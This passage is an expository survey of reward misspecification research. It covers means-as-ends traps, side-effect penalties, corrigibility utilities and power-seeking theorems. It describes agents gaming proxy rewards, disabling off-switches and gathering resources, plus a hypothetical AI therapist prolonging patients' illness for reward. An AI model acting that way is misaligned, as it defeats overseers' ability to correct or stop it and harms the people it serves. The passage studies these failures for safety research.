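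If the planner returns a plan that makes the stick first, the agent can't complete it. Building a bridge early doesn't help, because the machine doesn't count that bridge and later requires another, which the agent has no wood to build. The agent gets −1 per step until time runs out. If the machine is built from all the plans, it also allows the bridge to be built first, and the agent can learn that only this order works. The model is still wrong about the wood, but it no longer forces the agent into the wrong order.

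Varricchione and colleagues tested the three kinds of machine on building a bridge, getting gold, and getting either gold or a gem. The first two tasks each have two partial-order plans and four sequences, and the third has three partial-order plans and seven sequences. For each task, they made ten maps of 41 by 41 cells and trained every agent for 10 million steps. On all three tasks, the agent with all the plans earned the most reward, followed by agents with one partial-order plan and then agents with one sequence. The results for the single-plan and single-sequence agents combine agents trained on different plans, so they show how well an arbitrarily chosen plan does, and the best single plan may do better.

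On one map for the last task, the agent with all the plans collected the gem in 60 steps, as did an agent trained on the gem plan alone. An agent trained to get gold over a rope bridge took 63 steps. One trained to use an iron bridge still couldn't complete the task after 10 million steps.

The extra freedom slowed learning in every task, particularly the last. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions, so finding them all may be impractical. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied sample of plans instead. In the variant with two trees, a sample would help only if it included a plan that builds the bridge first.

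### Paying for the means

Learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end, so designers often add rewards for steps along the way. In one boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets on the course learned to circle through the same targets without finishing a lap. In a 1998 study by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle closer to a goal learned to ride in circles indefinitely.

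Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small reward for the means can have this effect. Their example has three states:

| State | Reward | Result of "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | reaches the means with probability ε, otherwise no change |
| Means | −1 | reaches the end |
| End | M | returns to the common state |

The agent can also choose "stay", which keeps it in the common state or at the means. In a crafting game, the common state could be searching for materials, the means working at a crafting station, and the end collecting gold, after which the search starts again. The measure of success is the average reward per step over the long run, without discounting.

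With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. Each round takes 17 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. Under the worst policy, the agent goes to the means and stays there, averaging −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of x at the means instead of −1. Staying there earns x per step, while going round earns (x + 20)/17. Staying is better if

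x > (x + 20)/17, which means x > 1.25.

A reward of 1.25 is one sixteenth of the reward of 20 for the end. Just below 1.25, the agent keeps collecting the 20, and its true average is 1.12. Just above 1.25, the agent stays at the means permanently, and its true average is −1. At exactly 1.25, the two policies tie, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines whether the agent gets the best or the worst result.

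Marklund and colleagues illustrate the effect with a reward of M/20 at the means, for small ε and large M. With the numbers above, M/20 is 1, which is too little to trap the agent because going round earns 21/17, or about 1.24. Whatever the size of M, a reward of M/20 can trap the agent only if ε is below 1/19. A smaller reward is enough to keep the agent at the means when opportunities to reach the end are rarer.

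They call the underlying mistake conflating reward with value. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end comes next. Since there is no discounting, value here is the expected total of future rewards, after subtracting the best achievable average from each. A proxy reward r̂ (the one the agent actually maximises) conflates the true reward r with the value V* if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*,

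for some positive number c, any number k, and a β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the reward, which doesn't change which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent treats value as if it were reward.

In the example, if we set the value of the common state to 0, the means has a value of about 16.8, close to the end's value of about 18.9, even though the means has a reward of −1. By the formula, the agent then stays at the means once β exceeds about 0.126, so a proxy that is 87% true reward and 13% value is enough to produce the worst possible policy.

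Theorem 1 generalizes this for the three-state example. However small the minimum degree of conflation is, the best policy for the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof, in an extended version of the paper (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.1, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. The calculation with M = 20 shows that these limits are stricter than necessary.

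Such a proxy can arise even if nobody deliberately rewards the means. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. The learning method assumes that their choices depend only on the rewards within the clips, but people also consider what is likely to follow. Someone who wants the gold may prefer a clip that ends with the agent at the crafting station, because gold comes next.

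Theorem 3 covers an extreme case where people compare single steps from the same state, judge them by their true value, and provide unlimited data. The learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, so β = 1. In the three-state example, the agent stays at the means whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/15, M only has to exceed about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that severe misalignment still follows.

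Both theorems apply only to this example, and there is no general result yet. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in 2018. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and it stayed at the top instead of continuing. In a hypothetical example, an AI therapist gets a reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. It may never help the patient resist for longer, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

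Greater competence makes this failure worse. In the three-state example, an agent that chooses between "move" and "stay" at random spends an average of 30 steps in the common state, two at the means and one at the end. Its true average is 18/33, or about 0.55, well above the −1 of an agent that perfectly maximises a bad proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a broader result: under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

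Designers can reward progress without creating this trap. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a bonus that depends on the difference between two states. It would give the agent x when it reaches the means and take x away when it leaves. Staying would earn no bonus, so the agent would go on to the end however large x was. Subtask graphs also avoid the trap, because each subtask gives its reward only once.

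An agent that stays at the means can still reach the end in one move, so a test of what it can still reach wouldn't detect a problem. Looking further ahead wouldn't help either, since the agent already maximises its long-run average reward. If the designer corrects the reward, the agent can go to the end on its next move. But in the variant with two trees, an agent that has already turned the near wood into a stick can't get the gold, however the designer changes its reward.

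## A box pushed into a corner: penalties for making states unreachable

In the crafting tasks, the agent lost a goal that was part of its own task. The lost goal can also belong to someone else, such as a person who wants to use the room after the agent finishes. If the reward leaves that goal out, even an agent that plans perfectly can make it unreachable.

A gridworld by Leike and colleagues tests whether an agent avoids changes it can't undo. It resembles Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal cell and loses 1 per step. When it walks into the box, the box moves one cell in the same direction if there is room. On the quickest route to the goal, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could push it back later.

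A separate score, which the agent doesn't observe, represents what the designer wants. It equals the reward, minus 5 if the box ends up against a wall or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. The longer route gets a higher score, but the reward reflects only its extra steps.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to earn a high reward and ignored whether they could still move the box back, as the researchers had expected.

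The designer could subtract 10 for cornered boxes, but would also have to think of every other kind of damage. An agent that stands still avoids all damage, but it scores −100 here because the attempt runs to its limit of 100 steps. Researchers therefore looked for a general side-effect penalty that doesn't need a list of things to protect.

### Measuring what the agent closes off

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's reward at each step as

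r − β·d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has just reached, and s′ is a baseline state to compare it with. The deviation measure d quantifies how far s falls short of s′ or differs from it, and β is the weight of the penalty.

The simplest measure is unreachability:

d = 1 − R(s; s′),

where R(s; s′) is the reachability of the baseline state from the current one. Without discounting or chance, d is 0 if the agent can get back and 1 if it can't.

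This measure fails in the box world. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't return to the exact starting state. Both routes incur the full penalty of 1, so the agent takes the short one. Once something irreversible has happened, further damage adds no penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one.

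Relative reachability fixes this by averaging the loss over all states x:

d = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. With the box in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. Pushing it to the right rules out far fewer states, so the penalty is smaller.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the states with goals. The agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it never gets paid for, and estimates how much it could earn from each. In the notation above, the measure is

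d = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where n is the number of auxiliary rewards and Vᵢ is the best achievable value under the i-th. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the total the agent could earn if it did nothing, so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

The auxiliary rewards in these tests did not need careful selection. They were random numbers assigned to states, and as few as five rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals are correlated. An agent that wedges a box into a corner does worse at almost any goal that involves moving the box, including one its designer forgot to specify.

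### Compared with what?

The starting state is an obvious baseline, but a penalty measured from it also counts changes the agent didn't cause. In a gridworld called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to walk to a goal cell. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is unreachable, so an agent penalized relative to the starting state takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

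The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own useful work, a behavior called offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

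Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. The agent is penalized only once for each action, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But some damage comes after the action that caused it. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the penalty is calculated, and one step later the baseline already includes the vase breaking. The agent therefore has to run simulations, called inaction rollouts, of what follows if it acts now and then stops, and of what follows if it does nothing at all.

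Krakovna and colleagues tested all nine combinations of measure and baseline on the box, the sushi and the vase on the belt:

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | fails on the box | fails on the box, and on the vase if discounted | fails on the box |
| Relative reachability | fails on the sushi | fails on the vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | passes all three |
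| Attainable utility | fails on the sushi | fails on the vase, with mixed results when counting only losses | passes all three |

The unreachability penalty passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't get back to the start whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect any choice.

For each penalty and each gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. The table therefore shows where a suitable weight exists, but a designer who cannot see the hidden score might not find that weight.

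In another test, an off-switch ends the attempt after two steps unless the agent disables it. Disabling the switch leaves the agent able to do more, so a penalty that counts only losses of ability doesn't discourage this. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, partly for this reason. Krakovna and colleagues note the drawback that this penalizes changes people would welcome.

The off-switch was one of five gridworlds in which Turner and colleagues compared seven agents. Only the full version of their method passed all five. Without the rollouts, it failed on the off-switch, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. At γ = 0.996, leaving out the rollouts reduces the penalty from 250 to 1 in a simple case before scaling. Relative reachability, tested with the inaction baseline and counting only losses, failed on the off-switch and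 on offsetting. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with their baseline and absolute differences, so the test is stronger evidence about those two choices than about replacing states with goals.

These grids have dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward by adding or removing certain cells. Disturbing green cells doesn't affect its reward but counts as a side effect. When the penalty used a single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration, the agent caused 28% to about 75% as many side effects as the same algorithm without a penalty, depending on the task. It earned more reward on two of the four tasks, about the same on one and less on the other.

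A cruder penalty, which applied to any cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more side effects than the attainable utility penalty on two of the tasks, where the patterns stayed still unless disturbed. On the task where new cells kept appearing, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

### The bridge with a penalty

In the bridge example with γ = 0.8, taking A first is worth 1 and taking B first is worth 0.902, so the agent takes A and the bridge collapses. Suppose the designer adds a penalty based on undiscounted relative reachability, with the stepwise inaction baseline. To keep the sum short, let the states differ only in what the agent holds: nothing, A, B or both. At the start, the agent can reach all four states.

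| Action | States reachable before | States reachable after | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A first | 4 | 1 | 0.75β |
| Take B first | 4 | 2 | 0.5β |
| Take A after B | 2 | 1 | 0.25β |

The agent takes B at step 3 and A at step 7, so the two orders are now worth:

A first: 1 − 0.75β

B first: γ²(1 − 0.5β) + γ⁶(1 − 0.25β) = 0.902 − 0.386β

They are equal at β = 0.098/0.364, or about 0.27. At higher weights, the agent prefers to take B first and saves the bridge until it has both. Above about 2.34, even that order has a negative value, so the agent stays where it is.

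The agent switches to taking B first only because the penalties then come later and are discounted more, which is less satisfying than the result itself. Before discounting, both orders add up to a penalty of 0.75β, because the agent ends in a state it can't leave, whether it holds both resources or only A.

With this baseline, a plain unreachability penalty can't make the agent switch orders. Each pick-up incurs a penalty of β, so taking A first is worth 1 − β and the other order is worth 0.902(1 − β). Taking A first has the higher value until β is so large that the agent prefers to do nothing.

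The result is more sensible if the penalty counts goals instead of states. Suppose there are two goals, "hold A at some point" and "hold B at some point". Taking A first puts one of them out of reach and brings a penalty of 0.5β, while taking B first brings no penalty. The agent switches to taking B first at β = 0.098/0.5, or about 0.20, and no weight is too high.

In the corridor, the two orders tied because the resources were equally far away and only the first one taken earned a reward. Any penalty weight β above zero breaks the tie. With the four-state count, taking B is worth γ(1 − 0.5β) and taking A is worth γ(1 − 0.75β), so the agent takes B and leaves A where someone can still ask for it.

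### A reward for being able to do the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want something else from the same surroundings later. Their agent gets a bonus for how well it could do an unknown future task from its current state s:

bonus = β·D(s)·Σᵢ F(i)·Vᵢ(s).

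F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is to reach a particular goal state. Vᵢ(s) is the value of the best policy for that task starting from state s. This value is γⁿ if the goal is n steps away and the environment is deterministic. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step. In the experiments, all goal states were equally likely.

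In this form, the bonus encourages the agent to interfere. Suppose the world is about to change permanently from one state to another, and the agent can stop it. While the world stays in the first state, both states are still reachable. At γ = 0.99, the agent prevents the change unless a future task that needs the second state is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs the first.

To prevent this, the 2020 paper adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the task's goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one n′, the task is worth γ to the power of the larger number. The customer eats the sushi if the agent does nothing, so the imaginary agent can never reach a goal that involves the sushi, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

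Without randomness, this bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. For each goal, relative reachability subtracts max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ), which equals γⁿ′ minus the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The agent can't affect γⁿ′, so reducing the penalty is equivalent to increasing the bonus.

The experiments compared the bonus with a reward for being able to return to the start. The games included the box, the sushi and a vase on the shortest path. In another game, Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins with an equal number of boxes in the way. Coins disappear when the agent takes them, so it can't finish without doing something irreversible. The table shows the average number of interferences per attempt for the sushi game, and of side effects per attempt for the others.

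| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent loses its bonus when it collects the first coin, and then pushes boxes against walls as freely as an agent without a bonus. The future-tasks agent goes around the boxes, because some possible tasks involve moving them. Exact calculation is feasible only in tiny worlds, and the neural network that replaces it fails to prevent a good deal of damage. For the exact agents, the weight was the highest value tried that still let the agent earn the full reward for its task. Unlike in the earlier tests, the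 weight didn't depend on a hidden score.

### Undoing the wrong things

The future-tasks method returns to the inaction baseline, even though an agent using that baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt. The 2020 paper defends this choice with another example, in which an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because in the simulation it does nothing afterwards and the door stays open. One step later, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the total penalty. With the inaction baseline, the vase would still be standing, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

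So an agent should sometimes undo what it did. It should close the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, since taking it off was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to make this distinction, for example by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is off the belt, instead of once for taking it off.

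*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three problems with this reply. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to outweigh other damage. Some tasks have no final state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. The paper suggests using a causal model to identify the effects of completing the task and protecting only those from being undone, but it leaves open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

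### When doing nothing is a bad standard

All of this assumes that inaction is a reasonable baseline. As Krakovna and colleagues noted in the earlier paper, an agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing for a moment, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, which is no worse than a crash. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone has to write one for each kind of task. Some environments also don't have an action that amounts to doing nothing.

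The 2020 paper replies that the baseline is only meant to represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't held responsible for events it didn't cause. This is convincing for the sushi example but less so for the car, where the agent is already driving and everyone depends on it to keep steering.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that small actions can have large, unpredictable consequences. An agent that walks around may change next month's weather, and the better it predicts, the more such changes it is penalized for. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent won't move, but if the weight is low, it may cause real damage, because the penalty is the same for a different pattern of clouds as for a hurricane. They describe Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact courses of events. Chance disturbances from elsewhere would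 then largely cancel out. In 2021, they knew of no method that did this.

### Which states count, and how much?

A penalty also has to weigh different losses against each other. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No single penalty weight fixes this, because a high one shuts down the plant and a low one permits the toxic waste.

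Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, learned from human feedback. In the attainable utility method, designers can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what they care about. Either way, people must again specify some of what matters, and they may leave something out. In the bridge example, the order changes at 0.27 if the penalty counts the four combinations of resources and at 0.20 if it counts the two goals. Counting the goals works better, but a designer who can list them already knows that someone may want B.

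The overall weight is hard to choose even after deciding which states to count. A common procedure is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing damage. With the four-state count, for example, the agent stays put at weights of 25 and 2.5, but at 0.25 it takes A and loses the bridge.

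The weight also depends on the baseline. If the agent compares with the starting state instead, it is penalized for the same loss again at every later step. At γ = 0.8, the discounted penalties over an endless run add up to five times a single penalty, so the order in the bridge example changes at a weight of about 0.054.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a similar penalty to let weaker overseers restrain a stronger agent. The penalty's weight is adjusted during use, rising after harmful outcomes and falling after safe ones. This can control the average rate of harm over many decisions, but if the agent faces only one irreversible choice, the weight rises too late to prevent the harm.

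The easiest of these objections to answer is that some tasks require irreversible acts. A strict ban would rule out making an omelette, but a penalty lets a large enough reward outweigh the loss of the eggs. This works only if the penalty's weight is moderate. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the attempt and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so an agent with a weight above 1 never went to the goal. In SafeLife, too, the agent stopped moving when the weight was high.

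*RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for violations that a program can check. An agent can avoid violations without doing anything useful, and *RLVP* reports that when the penalty was used without a task reward, task success fell to zero in every run.

### Putting the penalty above the task

If the weight is so hard to choose, a designer can give up on trading the penalty against the task and rank them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or switch them off. The agent has five utilities in strict order:

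1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off-switch working
3. telling the truth
4. leaving a set of auxiliary goals as attainable as before
5. doing the task

The ranking is lexicographic, as in a dictionary, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. The agent still adds up the five utilities, but with weights so far apart that a lower one can't make up for a loss in a higher one. If the task utility lies between −B and B, changing an action can gain at most 2B. Let c be the smallest change in the auxiliary goals that has to count. The weights α₄ and α₅ of the last two utilities must then satisfy

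α₄ > (2B/c)·α₅.

With B = 1 and c = 0.01, α₄ has to be more than 200 times α₅. Counting smaller changes requires a larger ratio. In a version from February 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding every change up to a multiple of some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a ratio of just over 20 is enough. Another option is to ignore changes below a threshold.

The two versions also differ in their baseline. The 2025 version compares against a world that stays exactly as it is, so it would also penalize the agent for changes that happen by themselves, much as in the sushi test. The 2026 version uses a stepwise inaction baseline, in which the rest of the world, including people, carries on during the step.

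Nayebi proves that in a one-step game with an off-switch, the best policy under this ranking always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the auxiliary goals unaffected. For the game with several steps, the proof gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly. In the 2026 version, Nayebi says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and that the next step is to find practical ways to learn the utilities.

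In the bridge example, ranking the penalty above the task has the same effect as giving it a very high weight. If the penalty counts the four combinations of resources, an agent that is allowed to stand still will take neither resource. If it counts the two goals, the agent takes B first and then A. Ranking removes the need to choose a weight, but the outcome still depends on choosing the auxiliary goals well. In Nayebi's design, a person would also have to approve each pick-up, which helps if that person knows about the bridge.

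In work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the task comes first, and the agent reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of task performance. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses this order, putting a constraint against harming others first and letting the agent pursue its own objective within it. It also points out that the attainable-utility and future-tasks methods protect the agent's own options. Those often overlap with other people's, as with the box in the corner, but not always. An agent that locks someone out of a room and keeps the key can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty may be close to zero.

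## Agents whose goal is set later

A side-effect penalty makes an agent keep options open for other people. An agent that doesn't yet know what its goal will be has its own reason to keep options open. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described an agent with only this reason to do so.

### An agent that will want something or its opposite

A utility function gives each outcome a number, which an agent with that function tries to maximise. In Armstrong's example, the utility function u is the number of paperclips in the world. The agent will maximise u if it later makes a certain observation, and −u if it doesn't. The observation has a 50% chance of occurring, and the agent can't affect it. It could be about a distant galaxy.

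Until then, an extra paperclip gains as much under u as it loses under −u, so the agent doesn't care how many there are. It does care how far it will be able to change the number. If M is the largest number of paperclips it could bring about after the observation, and m the smallest, its expected utility is

½M − ½m.

Suppose there are 20 paperclips, and the agent has a machine that works once and can either make ten or melt ten.

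| What the agent does today | M | m | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Bends five paperclips by hand | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| Uses the machine to make ten | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Gets a second machine | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Bending paperclips makes no difference, and using up the machine loses everything. The agent's best move is to get another machine, which is why Armstrong calls it a resource-gathering agent.

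The agent also avoids the mistake in the corridor, where taking A brings down the bridge to B. Let u be 1 if the agent ends up with only B, −1 if it ends up with only A, and 0 otherwise, and suppose it can't put anything down. If it takes nothing before the observation, it can get 1 under either u or −u. If it takes B early, it can get 1 under u but only 0 under −u, by also taking A, for an average of ½. If it takes A early, the average is 0. So it waits, even without a penalty for losing the bridge.

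Armstrong noticed that this agent still depends on u. If an official decided how many paperclips the world should have, the agent would try very hard to get that job, but it wouldn't care much about the same job for staples. A purer version has a probability distribution P over many utility functions, in which every function is exactly as likely as its opposite. Someone still has to choose P. If P covers only slight variations on u, the agent again cares about paperclips. Armstrong suggested giving simpler functions more weight. A commenter on an earlier version objected that no agent can be completely ignorant of its future goal, and that what it does will depend on the probabilities it starts with.

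### Preparing for a change of goal

Some proposals for corrigible agents make the agent indifferent to having its goal changed, so that it has no reason to resist. One method, utility indifference, adds a correction to the agent's utility so that it expects the same utility whether or not people intervene. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that when the intervention is a shutdown, the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to stay able to shut down safely.

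Armstrong illustrates the same fault with an example about money. An agent maximises u today, and everyone knows that it will maximise a different function, v, from tomorrow. Someone asks it for £1,000,000 and promises to return triple the amount tomorrow if it is still maximising u. The agent behaves as if it will always maximise u, so it hands over the money and never gets it back. It would also trade away things that are useful only for v, and might have to buy them back the next day at a higher price.

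What Armstrong calls a "pre-corriged" agent prepares for the change. Its utility today is

u + C·G,

where G is the utility of a resource-gathering agent and C sets how much preparation matters. If P(v) is the probability that the future goal will be v, then G gives v the weight

Q(v) = ½(P(v) + P(−v)).

This makes the agent prepare as if v and −v were equally likely. Without that symmetry, the agent would start pursuing v today and stop serving its present goal.

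Suppose the agent's goal in the corridor today is to have A by tonight, which is worth 1, and from tomorrow its goal will certainly be to have B. Both orders get it A by tonight, so an agent that serves only today's goal is indifferent between them and may bring down the bridge. For the pre-corriged agent, taking A first is worth 1. If it takes B first and then A, tomorrow it can keep B under v, for a utility of 1, or throw B away under −v, for a utility of 0. This order is worth 1 + ½C, so the agent saves the bridge for any C above zero.

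But if it can't throw B away, having B is worth 1 under v and −1 under −v. These cancel out, so the two orders tie again. The agent gives equal weight to wanting B and wanting to be rid of it, even though it will only ever want B. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent can spend effort preserving its ability to do something it has no chance of being asked to do.

### POWER: how well placed an agent is before it has a goal

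*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which supplied the argument about "most" reward functions in the corridor, also defines a measure of how much an agent can do from a given state. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who tested the measure in simulations, explains it by asking how an agent should position itself if it will have a goal but doesn't yet know which. The definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

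Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, E is the average over that distribution, and V*(s, γ) is the return of the best policy for R starting from state s. The return includes R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, but the formula subtracts it because the agent can't influence it. The factor in front turns a total over many steps into an average per step.

For the corridor, let the states be the four combinations of resources, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent can stay in any state indefinitely, and γ is close to 1, so only the best state it can reach matters. The expected maximum of n such rewards is n/(n + 1).

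| The agent has | States it can still end up in | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 0.80 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 |
| A | 1 | 0.50 |

Taking A first therefore reduces POWER more than taking B first does. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in a similar quantity, calculated from a few auxiliary rewards.

POWER also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In a maze that Harris simulated, an agent with a low discount factor had about equal POWER at every junction and the least at dead ends. With a high discount factor, POWER was concentrated near the centre of the maze, where no cell was far away.

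### What the theorems prove about Pac-Man

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* keeps the rules of movement but allows any reward function. In its example, going left gets the player killed by a ghost, ending the game, while going right leaves thousands of other final states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although few resemble the game's score.

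Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce this to three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Only two of the six possible rankings put death first, just as only two favour the narrower choice in the corridor. Each reward function that favours dying therefore has two counterparts that favour staying alive.

The theorems assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that its policy is optimal. One theorem holds for every discount factor, but requires that whatever the agent could do after the narrower action has an exact counterpart, step for step, after the wider one. Another covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. It compares only where the agent can end up after each action, and the two sets of end points must not overlap.

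A critic who discussed the paper online with Alexander Turner, its lead author, gave a case where they do overlap. A car on a one-way street can stop or drive on, and reaching the last position amounts to being shut down. With five positions and random rewards, the best position is beyond the first in four cases out of five, so most reward functions favour leaving the first position even though it has the most POWER. Turner agreed that acting optimally can differ from seeking POWER in this way, but noted that most policies still avoid the last position.

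The critic also considered a version of Pac-Man with ghosts that move at random. No policy is then guaranteed to reach a particular final state, so the exact match that the theorem requires no longer exists. The paper lists irregular randomness as an obstacle for future work.

Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the assumption of optimality. They show that a decision procedure only needs to be "retargetable", meaning that swapping the values of outcomes can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. A procedure that always makes the same choice isn't retargetable.

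*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar, applies the swapping argument to a trained agent in a situation it hasn't met before. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown no longer best, provided γ is high enough. The step from this result to a probability relies on the assumption that all reward functions that fit the training equally well are equally likely.

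*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this assumption is implausible. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This objection weakens any prediction about what trained agents will do, but it doesn't affect the counting of reward functions.

### Would most agents spare the vase?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also considers a robot crossing a room that contains a vase, and suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase because that would reduce the available options. The critic objected that a reward function that ignores the vase gives no reason to spare it. Among the other reward functions, swapping "intact" and "broken" in every state turns each one that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, and vice versa, so there are equally many of each.

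Turner replied that the claim should have been that most optimal policies won't break the vase immediately, though they may break it later. The final version of the paper includes the word "immediately" for this reason. The critic argued that the same swap defeats the revised claim too.

A small example can test both positions. Suppose the robot can break the vase today or tomorrow, and gets a reward of 1 for exactly one of four things:

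| Rewarded state | Return if it leaves the vase today | Return if it breaks the vase today |
|---|---|---|
| Intact tonight | 1 | 0 |
| Broken tonight | 0 | 1 |
| Intact tomorrow night | 1 | 0 |
| Broken tomorrow night | 1 | 1 |

Two of the four rewards are for an intact vase and two are for a broken one, as the critic's swap implies. But leaving the vase alone today is optimal for three of them, while breaking it today is optimal for only two. The difference comes from the last row, because the robot can break an intact vase later but can't repair a broken one.

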